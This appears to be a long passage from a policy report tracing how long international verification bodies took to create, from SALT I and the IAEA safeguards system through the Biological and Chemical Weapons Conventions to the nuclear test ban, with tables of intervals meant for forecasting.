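Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, concludes that governments should keep talking even when they are making no progress, because a crisis may suddenly make them willing to agree. By 1963 they had already argued through most of the issues and knew what a limited ban would contain. This is plausible, although the talks had broken off for about a year, and one case cannot show how much of the agreement was due to the earlier work and how much to the crisis. For forecasting, the nine months from the crisis to signature is probably the most useful of these figures. It applies when a shock comes after years of preparation and the parties are willing to give up inspection.

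### SALT I, and limits that satellites could check

The United States and the Soviet Union again did without inspectors when they first limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. Thirty months later, on 26 May 1972, the two governments signed a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I. They chose limits that each side could check from outside the other's territory, mainly with satellites.

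The missile defence treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise doubts about compliance in private. They established it in December 1972, 37 months after the talks began. It had a commissioner and advisers from each side but no inspectors or independent staff, so it counts as a forum and barely meets this report's definition of an international body. On-site inspection of these arsenals came only with the later START treaties, the first of which entered into force in 1994, according to Wasil and colleagues.

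SALT I shows that hostile governments can set up a permanent channel in about three years. Sokov points out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it during the Vietnam War, while the Soviet Union was supporting North Vietnam. He argues that they needed a political decision, not mutual trust, and that the Nixon administration deliberately limited the war's effect on relations with Moscow.

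### A nuclear-free zone and a small agency

The Cuban crisis had also frightened Latin American governments, which did not want anyone to deploy nuclear weapons in the region again. In April 1963 the presidents of five countries called for a treaty to keep these weapons out of the region. Delegates from 21 countries opened the text for signature on 14 February 1967 in Tlatelolco, the part of Mexico City that gave the treaty its name.

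The treaty provided for an agency, known by its Spanish initials OPANAL, to oversee compliance. The agency could start work once the treaty bound eleven states, which happened in April 1969, six years after the presidents' declaration. It held its first general conference that September. OPANAL could stay small because the treaty left routine inspection to the IAEA. Mexico's safeguards agreement, in force from September 1968, was the first outside Western Europe to cover a country's entire nuclear programme.

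Argentina and Brazil, whose membership mattered most, took far longer to become full parties. They had the most advanced nuclear programmes in Latin America and were the most able to build a bomb. Both claimed that the treaty permitted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Argentina refused to ratify, and Brazil ratified but did not bring the treaty fully into force for itself. Both became full parties only in 1994, 31 years after the first proposal, whereas OPANAL took about six years to create.

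### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In October 1958, Ireland proposed a global response to the spread of nuclear weapons. Carlson and colleagues count three years of discussion before the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted the Irish resolution in 1961. An eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva took up the issue in 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft treaty in the late summer of 1965.

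In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). They had agreed that other states should not have the bomb, but not yet on how to check, so they left Article III, on safeguards, blank. Intensive talks produced the missing article, and the General Assembly adopted the complete text on 12 June 1968. States began signing the treaty on 1 July. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, when 43 states had ratified it, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

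The NPT took 9.7 years from the Irish proposal to reach signature and 11.4 to enter into force. From the first American draft, it took 2.9 and 4.6 years. As with the IAEA, governments spent most of the time finding a deal that the leading powers wanted and relatively little drafting it.

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Using an agency that already had inspectors and rules, instead of creating a new inspectorate, must have saved several years. But the existing rules did not fit the treaty, because they applied to particular reactors or shipments and a state could legally keep other material outside them.

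### From one reactor to nearly every country

In April 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to all the agency's members, to write a model for the new agreements. It had to work quickly because the NPT gave the first parties 180 days to start negotiating with the IAEA and another 18 months to finish. The committee met 82 times between June 1970 and 10 March 1971, and the Board promptly approved its model. Specialists still call the model by its document number, INFCIRC/153, and the agency published the corrected version in June 1972. Finland had already rehearsed the negotiation with the agency's staff, and its agreement was the first of the new kind to enter into force, on 9 February 1972, according to the IAEA's *50 years of NPT Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

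The large industrial countries came later. West Germany and the four other members of Euratom without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the NPT until they knew exactly what inspections they would face. They wanted Euratom to apply the safeguards and the IAEA only to make spot checks. The IAEA refused, and the two inspectorates eventually agreed to work side by side. Japan insisted on terms as good as Euratom's. Fischer calls the technical justification for these special terms "a convenient fiction", since their real purpose was to get West Germany and Japan to ratify. The Euratom agreement entered into force in February 1977 and Japan's that December.

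The table follows the system from when the statute entered into force. It counts states with agreements or approved agreements, unless noted otherwise. Some of those states had only one small reactor.

| Step | Date | Years since July 1957 | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off rules for one reactor | January 1959 | 1.5 | 1 (Japan) |
| First general rules | January 1961 | 3.5 | No reliable count |
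| First inspection | 1962 | About 5 | At least 7 |
| Rules extended to large reactors | February 1964 | 6.6 | 11 (June 1964) |
| Rules for fuel plants complete | June 1968 | 10.9 | 32 (June 1970) |
| Comprehensive model drafted | March 1971 | 13.6 | 29 negotiating (June 1971) |
| First comprehensive NPT agreement in force | February 1972 | 14.5 | 1 of the new kind (Finland) |
| Euratom agreement in force | February 1977 | 19.6 | 5 more, including West Germany |

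The IAEA took about five years to inspect anything, more than fourteen to check a whole country under the NPT, and almost twenty to check West Germany, the country the Soviet Union cared about most. By 2022 safeguards reached nearly 190 countries, according to the agency.

The agency was responsible for only part of the delay. Nobody could have designed NPT inspections in 1957, because the treaty did not exist and few countries had much to inspect. But politics slowed the first four years. The Board spent two years on rules for small reactors, but wrote a far more ambitious system in about a year once Moscow supported it.

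### Iraq and the repair of 1997

Even under the comprehensive system, the agency's inspectors in practice checked whether a state's declarations were accurate but had no good way to find out whether they were complete. During the 1970–71 talks, the Euratom governments had succeeded in limiting routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason to look in a particular place.

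Iraq had belonged to the inspection system since 1972. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They found three secret programmes for enriching uranium and work on a bomb design. The secret effort had apparently begun in 1981. Routine inspections had correctly found no significant diversion of Iraq's declared material. Iraq had pursued a bomb with undeclared material and plants, partly at a research centre that inspectors were already visiting. The head of the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons estimated that Iraq might have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months.

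The Board began in February 1992 by reaffirming the agency's existing right to make special inspections at undeclared sites. The agency tried to use that right in North Korea in February 1993, after finding signs of undeclared plutonium, but North Korea refused. Later that year the agency started a reform programme, called 93+2 because it was supposed to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. Some of its measures, such as taking environmental samples at declared plants and arriving unannounced, needed no new legal authority.

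In May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq and almost forty after the statute entered into force, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it declares much more about its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit related places beyond its declared plants. Each state has to conclude its own protocol with the agency before it is bound by these terms.

Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when things were going well and gave it more to do after something went badly wrong. Iraq fits that pattern, as do the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which governments strengthened the agency's role in nuclear safety. The agency already existed each time, so governments could expand its powers without founding a new body. Even so, eight NPT parties without nuclear weapons still had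 no comprehensive safeguards agreement in September 2021, more than half a century after the treaty entered into force, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

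## Biological weapons, 1968 to 2026: a quick treaty without an inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans a whole class of weapons. Governments took less than four years to get from the first proposal to signature in 1972, partly because they left out inspection. Members have been trying to add some form of verification since 1991, but as of October 2026 the convention still has no inspectors and only a handful of permanent staff.

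### From a British paper to a treaty

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. In the 1960s diplomats usually treated the two kinds of weapon as one problem. On 6 August 1968, in a working paper for the eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, Britain suggested splitting them and dealing with biological weapons first. Britain conceded that verification in the usual sense was impossible, and suggested that a group of experts under the United Nations might instead investigate when one party accused another of cheating. Britain's draft treaty of 10 July 1969 would have had the UN secretary-general look into any alleged use of biological weapons.

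On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He also endorsed the aims of the British draft. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The Soviet Union still wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons. So did many non-aligned states, which feared that a separate treaty on biological weapons would long delay a ban on chemical ones. They were right, since the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies dropped the demand for a single treaty and presented a draft on biological weapons and toxins alone. In August the United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts, as they had with the NPT four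 years earlier, and the committee finished its text the following month.

The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It needed 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, so any of the three could have blocked it. The US Senate did not approve it until December 1974, mainly because of a dispute over an older treaty, the Geneva Protocol, which the Senate was considering at the same time. The government and senators disagreed about whether the protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces had used in Vietnam. The convention entered into force on 26 March 1975.

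The table gives the intervals to the nearest month.

| Clock starts at | Signature (10 April 1972) | Entry into force (26 March 1975) |
|---|---|---|
| British working paper (6 August 1968) | 44 | 80 |
| British draft treaty (10 July 1969) | 33 | 69 |
| Nixon's renunciation (25 November 1969) | 29 | 64 |
| Soviet draft on biological weapons alone (30 March 1971) | 12 | 48 |

None of these figures measures the creation of an international body, because the convention did not create one. Negotiators dropped the British idea of a UN investigation during the talks. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. No state made such a complaint until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme, and the Council declined to investigate.

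### Why governments agreed so quickly

American officials did not think they were giving up much. Biological weapons depend on the weather, take days to work and may infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that a cloud of germs could cover a very large area. This was another reason to want a ban, because such weapons were also cheap and might let much poorer countries threaten a superpower.

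Nixon's decision also removed the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan, that of who would disarm first. The United States had already said it would disarm unilaterally. It would give up nothing more by signing a treaty, so it had less reason to insist on inspecting others first.

Separating biological from chemical weapons made an early deal on biological weapons easier because armies valued chemical weapons more. Both superpowers had large stocks of chemical weapons, and several countries had used them in war. In exchange for the early deal, states promised in the BWC to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

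The lack of verification probably mattered most. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for a quarter of a century, and biology would have been difficult to inspect even with Soviet cooperation. As Richard Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the ban depends on purpose. A state may hold any germ or toxin for peaceful reasons, provided the type and quantity fit those reasons. This wording covers germs that nobody has yet discovered, but it also means that an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer has not necessarily found a violation. Nuclear inspectors can check whether plutonium is missing from a stock, but biological inspectors would have no comparable quantity to track, because a biologist can grow a new stock from a few cells.

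It is not clear why the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971. It may have concluded that the United States had really given up its biological weapons and that holding out had become embarrassing. It may also have cared little about the terms because nobody could check compliance, and its secret expansion of its own weapons programme after signing fits that explanation.

### Sverdlovsk and the programme behind it

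Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work. These institutes and military laboratories developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and was much larger than the one the United States had closed.

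In early April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to fall ill with anthrax, and at least 66 died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, and in March 1980, while BWC members were holding their first review conference, the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation. Soviet officials again blamed meat, and the convention gave the United States no right to send inspectors to check.

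The story lasted more than a decade. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented it to audiences in the United States, where some experts found it believable. One of them was Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to renounce the weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, said that the military had caused it.

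Meselson then led a team to the city. The researchers interviewed survivors and families and plotted where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Sheep and cattle had died further out along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way that day. The team published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the leak.

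Wasil and colleagues take the Soviet case as evidence that the BWC relied too heavily on what states reported about themselves. That seems right about Sverdlovsk. The evidence there was still clear to outsiders thirteen years later, so investigators with a right to enter could probably have established the cause within weeks. It is less certain that routine inspections would have exposed Biopreparat, because routine IAEA inspections had missed Iraq's secret nuclear work, and biological work is easier to hide.

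The convention is also defensible as it stands. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that biological weapons spread less widely over the past half-century than many people had feared, and gives the BWC much of the credit. It is hard to say how much the BWC deserves, because the weapons' military drawbacks would have put many governments off anyway. If the negotiators of 1971 had demanded inspections, they would probably have ended up with no treaty at all.

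### Ten years of work on an inspectorate

The revelations about Iraq and the Soviet Union put inspection back on the agenda. In September 1991 a review conference asked government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met four times over the next two years and examined 21 techniques, including satellite images, trade data, interviews, sampling and inspectors stationed permanently at a plant. It found that no technique was enough alone, but that some would be useful, especially in combination. A special conference in September 1994 accepted this and set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would add compliance measures to the BWC.

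The negotiators began in January 1995 and held 24 sessions. They planned an organization with its own inspectors. Governments would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants to the organization. Its inspectors would visit some declared sites at random, ask about unclear declarations, and investigate suspected violations.

Each part of this had opponents. Several Western governments wanted frequent visits, while the United States wanted few visits, with strict limits. Russia wanted agreed lists of dangerous agents and permitted quantities, which other states thought would weaken a ban based on purpose. Iran, China and some developing countries objected to Western export controls on biological equipment, and the exporting states refused to give them up. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a complete compromise text, hoping governments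 would settle the remaining disagreements before the review conference that autumn.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the text and that redrafting could not save it. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because countless ordinary laboratories and breweries could do forbidden work and leave little trace. He also argued that it would let foreigners into American biodefence laboratories and drug companies, where they might learn military or commercial secrets. Washington also feared that the protocol would undermine its export controls. Of these objections, Wasil and colleagues single out the concern about proprietary information.

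Supporters of the protocol, including most of America's European allies, replied that it was meant to make cheating riskier, and that inspectors could do this without proving every country innocent. The text let a host government restrict access to sensitive rooms and documents. Inspectors were already visiting commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with similar protections. Critics of the American position also complained that American negotiators had spent years limiting the visits and were now rejecting the result as too weak.

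Better drafting could probably have eased the worry about secrets. The doubt about catching cheats is harder to answer, because it applies to almost any inspectorate for biology. But Washington was comparing the protocol with reliable detection, when the actual alternative was no inspection at all.

The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the negotiations. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), some delegates wanted to continue without the United States, but the consensus rule prevented them. The states that first drafted the IAEA's statute, by contrast, had been ready to go ahead without the Soviet Union.

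Two months later, in September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. A shock like this might have revived the talks, but it did not change American policy on the protocol. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States asked the members to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The others refused, and the conference broke off for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, the members settled for annual meetings to exchange information.

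### A secretariat of three

In December 2006 the next review conference agreed to create the Implementation Support Unit. It had three staff in the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. They organized meetings, collected members' reports and helped governments that wanted to join the treaty or pass the laws it required. They had no power to check whether the reports were true.

The unit is still very small, though the 2022 review conference added one post. In the late 2010s, the convention's entire budget, including meetings, was about $1.4 million a year.

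Most of the information the unit handles comes from confidence-building measures, a system of annual declarations about laboratories, outbreaks and past weapons programmes that members agreed in 1986. By early December 2025 the unit had received 117 declarations for that year, the sixth consecutive annual record, according to CBW Events. Almost two in five of the BWC's 189 members had not sent one.

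The Implementation Support Unit has a mandate and permanent staff, so it narrowly qualifies as an international body by this report's definition. By that count, the BWC acquired one 38 years after the British paper and almost 32 years after entry into force. But the unit serves a forum and was never meant to be the inspectorate that the Ad Hoc Group had planned. The attempt to create that inspectorate failed after almost ten years of work, counting from the start of the expert study, or six and a half years from the Ad Hoc Group's first session.

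### The working group of 2022

American policy had changed by 2021, when Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins proposed a new group of experts to look for ways to strengthen the convention. In December 2022, during the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the review conference agreed to create a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if it could. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said the main achievement was to break a "21-year-old deadlock", according to a United Nations transcript.

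Members also asked the working group to design two standing mechanisms, one to advise them on advances in science and technology and another to help poorer countries benefit from peaceful biology, for instance through training and laboratory projects. The two are politically linked because many developing countries want practical help in return for tighter controls, much as they did when states created the IAEA.

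In 2024 many governments wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to launch both mechanisms early. Russia blocked this in December 2024, relying on an interpretation of the working group's mandate that the plan's supporters rejected. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, then tried to get everything into one final report. In the week of 8 December 2025, delegates had only just reached page 21 of his 29-page draft when time ran out. They had agreed on about half of the text.

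Russia spoke more often than any other country that week. Guthrie wrote that he could not tell whether its delegates wanted a better report or were trying to use up the time. The members' annual meeting opened the following Monday and closed the same day because Russia objected to the rules on observers, as it had in the two previous years.

Progress was quicker in 2026. The agreed share of the draft rose from roughly 60 to 75 per cent during a week of talks in February, according to CBW Events, and reached 93.5 per cent by the end of the next session, on 21 August. That figure includes passages agreed only in informal meetings, and it is a poor measure of how close the group is to finishing because the chairman had set the most divisive issues aside. The members still disagree about sanctions and export restrictions, about how much their annual meeting may decide, and about whether the new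 mechanisms need consensus to act. All agreement is provisional, so any state can withdraw earlier concessions if the report as a whole fails.

The draft would give the convention more of an institution than it has ever had. Up to 25 scientists would sit on a committee that reports on new developments, and the Implementation Support Unit would get more staff. Guthrie reported estimates that the first phase would cost two to three times the current budget. On verification, members have agreed only to set up another working group. Under the 2025 plan, the group would meet for 20 days a year until the review conference after next, due in 2032. Members have not settled whether the measures it considers must be legally binding.

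### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would work to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was unexpected because an earlier Republican administration had ended the protocol talks, and it drew unusual political attention to the subject. But Trump did not explain in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it flagged a suspicious laboratory.

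Guthrie raised two difficulties soon afterwards. Secret intelligence used to train a shared system might leak, and an accused country would have little reason to accept the system's conclusions if nobody could see how it reached them. Software could plausibly help analysts search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, which are among the sources the VEREX experts considered in the 1990s. But states would still need an institution to control the system and send people to check its findings, so the proposal does not avoid the question the protocol tried to answer.

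The United States held an event on the idea in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, attended, but many aspects remained unresolved, according to CBW Events. Guthrie's reports on the formal sessions of February and August 2026 do not mention the proposal. In February, American delegates argued for limiting the discussion of verification to the convention's bans on making and keeping the weapons and its duty to destroy them. In August, they questioned wording about legally binding measures. On this evidence, the proposal has so far led to a speech and a side event, but no text for other governments to negotiate.

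### What the December session can decide

The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's meeting page, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If members adopt the report there, the review conference due in 2027 can approve it and start the two mechanisms. Bencini told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that the process "risks imploding" without agreement. Guthrie thinks many governments would be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks if members fail to agree.

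As of October 2026, the working group is almost four years old and its outcome is undecided. It could still produce an advisory body about five years after receiving its mandate, which would be fairly quick. An inspectorate is much further away. When Russian delegates argued in December 2025 that the rules for a new fund should allow for a future BWC organization, others replied that such an organization was "a decade or more" away even if negotiations started at once. That estimate was part of an argument about the fund, not a careful forecast, but it is easy to believe because ten years of work in the 1990s did not produce even an agreed text.

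## Inspection bodies, 1980 to 1997: chemical weapons, nuclear tests and two special cases

States signed the BWC in 1972 and took another twenty years to agree on a ban on chemical weapons. Unlike the BWC, the chemical weapons treaty created an inspectorate, which has the right to enter army depots and private factories. In the 1990s, states also agreed on a nuclear test ban, which is still not in force, and created two smaller inspectorates unusually fast, one for Iraq and one for Argentina and Brazil.

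### From a working group to a treaty

The Geneva disarmament conference put chemical weapons on its agenda on 15 August 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*. Several governments presented drafts in the 1970s, and the United States and the Soviet Union worked on a joint proposal. *Genesis and Historical Development*, by the National Authority CWC, which implements the treaty in India, traces the secretariat, the use of inspections and other parts of the eventual Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) to those bilateral talks. But the conference did not set up a working group until 17 March 1980, and at first the group could only define the issues.

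The talks became more serious in 1984. The UN secretary-general announced that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war against Iran, and in April Vice President George Bush presented a complete American draft treaty. It included mandatory challenge inspections, which one party could demand at short notice if it suspected another of cheating. The conference now let the group write a treaty. The group kept a "rolling text", a running draft that showed which passages governments had agreed on and which they still disputed.

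Some diplomats suspected that the United States had asked for challenge inspections because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted them and offered to go further. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had already accepted on-site inspection of military exercises in Europe in 1986, and it accepted inspectors at missile bases in December 1987. The change therefore seems to have come from the new Soviet leadership's general policy rather than from the working group's seven years of work.

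The United States then became more cautious about its own proposal because inspectors might visit secret American sites that had nothing to do with chemicals. In September 1989 Bush, by then president, told the General Assembly that he no longer sought total verifiability, but "a level of verification that gives us confidence to go forward". In 2001 his son's administration held the BWC protocol to a stricter standard.

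The final text lets a host government cover sensitive equipment and papers. However, inspectors can arrive only 12 hours after giving notice, according to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it, so no government can veto an inspection of itself.

Photographs of Iraq's chemical attack on Kurdish civilians in March 1988 increased the pressure for a treaty. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a separate agreement to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to no more than 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. It never entered into force, but it showed other governments that the two countries with the largest stocks meant to disarm.

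As the superpowers settled their differences, other disputes became more important. Several Arab governments wanted to link chemical disarmament to nuclear disarmament. Many developing countries cared mainly about buying chemicals freely. In August 1992 the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting states, promised to review its controls on trade with countries that kept to the treaty. According to the Indian history, this concession was probably the key to broad support. The United States also gave up its demand to keep a reserve of chemical weapons for retaliation.

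Bush had obtained a one-year deadline for finishing the talks. The German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, wrote a complete draft with his own compromises on the disputed passages, and the conference adopted a revised version on 3 September 1992. States began signing the treaty in Paris on 13 January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997.

The table gives the intervals in years.

| Clock starts at | Signature (January 1993) | Entry into force (April 1997) | First inspection (June 1997) |
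|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva agenda (August 1968) | 24.4 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Working group (March 1980) | 12.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| American draft (April 1984) | 8.7 | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Soviet acceptance of challenge inspection (August 1987) | 5.4 | 9.7 | 9.8 |

UNODA, the UN disarmament office, counts twelve years of negotiations, starting from the working group. Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, counts about twenty, starting from the signing of the BWC. Walker, who worked on arms control at the British foreign ministry during the talks, partly credits the end of the Cold War for the convention.

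The last row of the table is the most useful for forecasting. It starts when the main rivals had already accepted intrusive inspection in principle, yet the first inspection came almost ten years later. The IAEA's first inspection came more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech. These are only two cases, but both suggest that an inspectorate takes most of a decade to begin work, even after the leading powers want one.

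### What the chemical industry contributed

A ban on chemical weapons also affects ordinary factories. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Inspectors who visited only military sites would miss companies that could supply a secret programme.

The treaty deals with this by separating the ban from the inspection lists. Walker explains that the ban covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet discovered, unless its owner has a permitted purpose. Three lists, known as schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and which plants inspectors visit. When governments argued over similar lists for the BWC protocol, the CWC was already a precedent for combining lists with a ban based on purpose.

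The chemical industry participated actively in the Geneva talks from 1986. In late 1988 governments began trial inspections at industrial and military sites, which showed companies what inspectors would need and what companies could safely withhold. The negotiators exempted some sectors from routine visits and wrote rules to protect trade secrets. José Bustani, the first head of the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, credited those assurances with making such intrusive inspection acceptable in his *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997).

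Companies had commercial reasons to cooperate. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, so a company in such a country could lose customers. The main American chemical trade association lobbied for the treaty, and the Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. American drug companies never gave the BWC protocol comparable support.

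Industry's consent probably did more to get the treaty approved than to shorten the negotiations. The talks lasted another six years after companies joined them, and the trials added work. But the trials gave governments evidence that inspectors could visit a factory without taking its secrets, and they made it harder for opponents to claim to speak for business. After the treaty's first ten years, openDemocracy reported that inspectors had visited commercial plants more than 1,100 times without overburdening the industry.

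### Inspecting after 33 days

The CWC was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. No government had a veto, not even the United States or Russia, which had the largest stocks. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in late 1996, which fixed the date of entry into force. The United States ratified four days before that date, and Russia joined after it, in December 1997.

A preparatory commission had been working in The Hague since 8 February 1993, less than four weeks after the treaty opened for signature. It hired a provisional secretariat, set up a laboratory and an equipment store, drafted rules on confidentiality and safety, and planned the inspectors' training. The first 148 candidates trained from 12 January to 20 May 1997, many of them in member states' facilities (OPCW, 2004). Most of the course took place before the OPCW legally existed.

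The members held their first conference that May and approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already taken, according to Leklem's *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*. By then the secretariat had 138 inspectors. They began the first inspection on 1 June 1997, 33 days after entry into force, at an American plant that was destroying chemical weapons. By the end of the year they had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998).

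Wasil and colleagues describe the OPCW as modelled on the IAEA, but the IAEA took about five years to reach the same point. The CWC's negotiators, unlike the IAEA's, put detailed inspection rules into the treaty, and governments then had four years to prepare. The OPCW's fast start therefore partly reflects governments' earlier work, and forecasters who cite the 33 days should also count the years before them.

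The commission could not agree on several matters, including what equipment inspectors could use and who would pay for some inspections, and passed them on as "unresolved issues". Only 36 per cent of member states submitted their first declarations within the required 30 days, and about 30 per cent had still sent nothing by the end of the year. Inspectors spent more than three-quarters of their working days in the United States, mostly watching the destruction of its stocks. They spent only about 8 per cent of their days on the chemical industry and on permitted uses of the most dangerous chemicals.

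The commission's planners had expected three countries to declare chemical weapons. By December 1997, before Russia joined, eight had declared either weapons or a past ability to make them. This suggests that the prospect of inspection led governments to disclose information they had previously withheld. No country requested a challenge inspection that year or in the following quarter-century, although negotiators had spent years arguing over such inspections.

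### Syria in 2013

Sixteen years later, governments gave the OPCW a new task within weeks. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. On 14 September, the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. That same day Syria, which had never joined the CWC, submitted its papers to join.

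The OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council approved the plan on 27 September. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, 17 days after the American–Russian agreement and 41 days after the attack. Syria began destroying equipment under their supervision within a week, and by the end of October it had disabled all the production equipment it had declared. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

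The OPCW could move this quickly because it already had inspectors, laboratories and procedures. It had also lent staff to a UN team that was in Damascus when the attack happened. The politics were also unusually favourable, because Syria faced military strikes if it refused, and Russia, its main ally, had helped to design the plan.

Syria did not declare everything, and investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. In 2018 the OPCW's members gave the secretariat a team to identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights. According to Wasil, Russia used its position in the Security Council to block stronger measures. The mission is therefore good evidence of how fast an existing inspectorate can take on a new task, but weaker evidence that it can force a government to disarm completely.

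As a precedent, the 17 days are comparable to the IAEA's expanded role in Iraq rather than to the time needed to create a body. Governments that want fast action in a future crisis would need an organization with trained staff before the crisis starts.

### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, a month after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union made a similar proposal a year later. A treaty in 1963 banned only some tests, and another attempt by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to negotiate a complete ban ended without a treaty in 1980.

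Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened in Geneva in January 1994 and took less than three years. The Cold War was over, and Russia and the United States had already stopped testing. In May 1995 the members of the NPT agreed to extend it indefinitely and, as part of the deal, set 1996 as the deadline for a test ban. The technical work was also well advanced, because a group of seismologists had been designing and testing a worldwide exchange of earthquake data in Geneva since 1976.

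The hardest political question was which states had to join. Britain, Russia and China wanted the treaty to bind India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the NPT. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the negotiators settled on a list of 44 countries, all members of the conference with nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 have ratified it.

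India objected to a rule that put pressure on it to join, and in August 1996 it blocked the treaty text in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could decide by majority and adopted it on 10 September. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed on the first day. However, India remained on the list of states that had to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force.

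Ratification began well but then slowed. According to the dates in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 26 of the 44 listed states had ratified by the end of 1999. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. In February 2012 Indonesia became the 36th listed state to ratify, and none has since. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia withdrew its 2000 ratification in November 2023, citing the US failure to ratify.

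Nine ratifications are therefore missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

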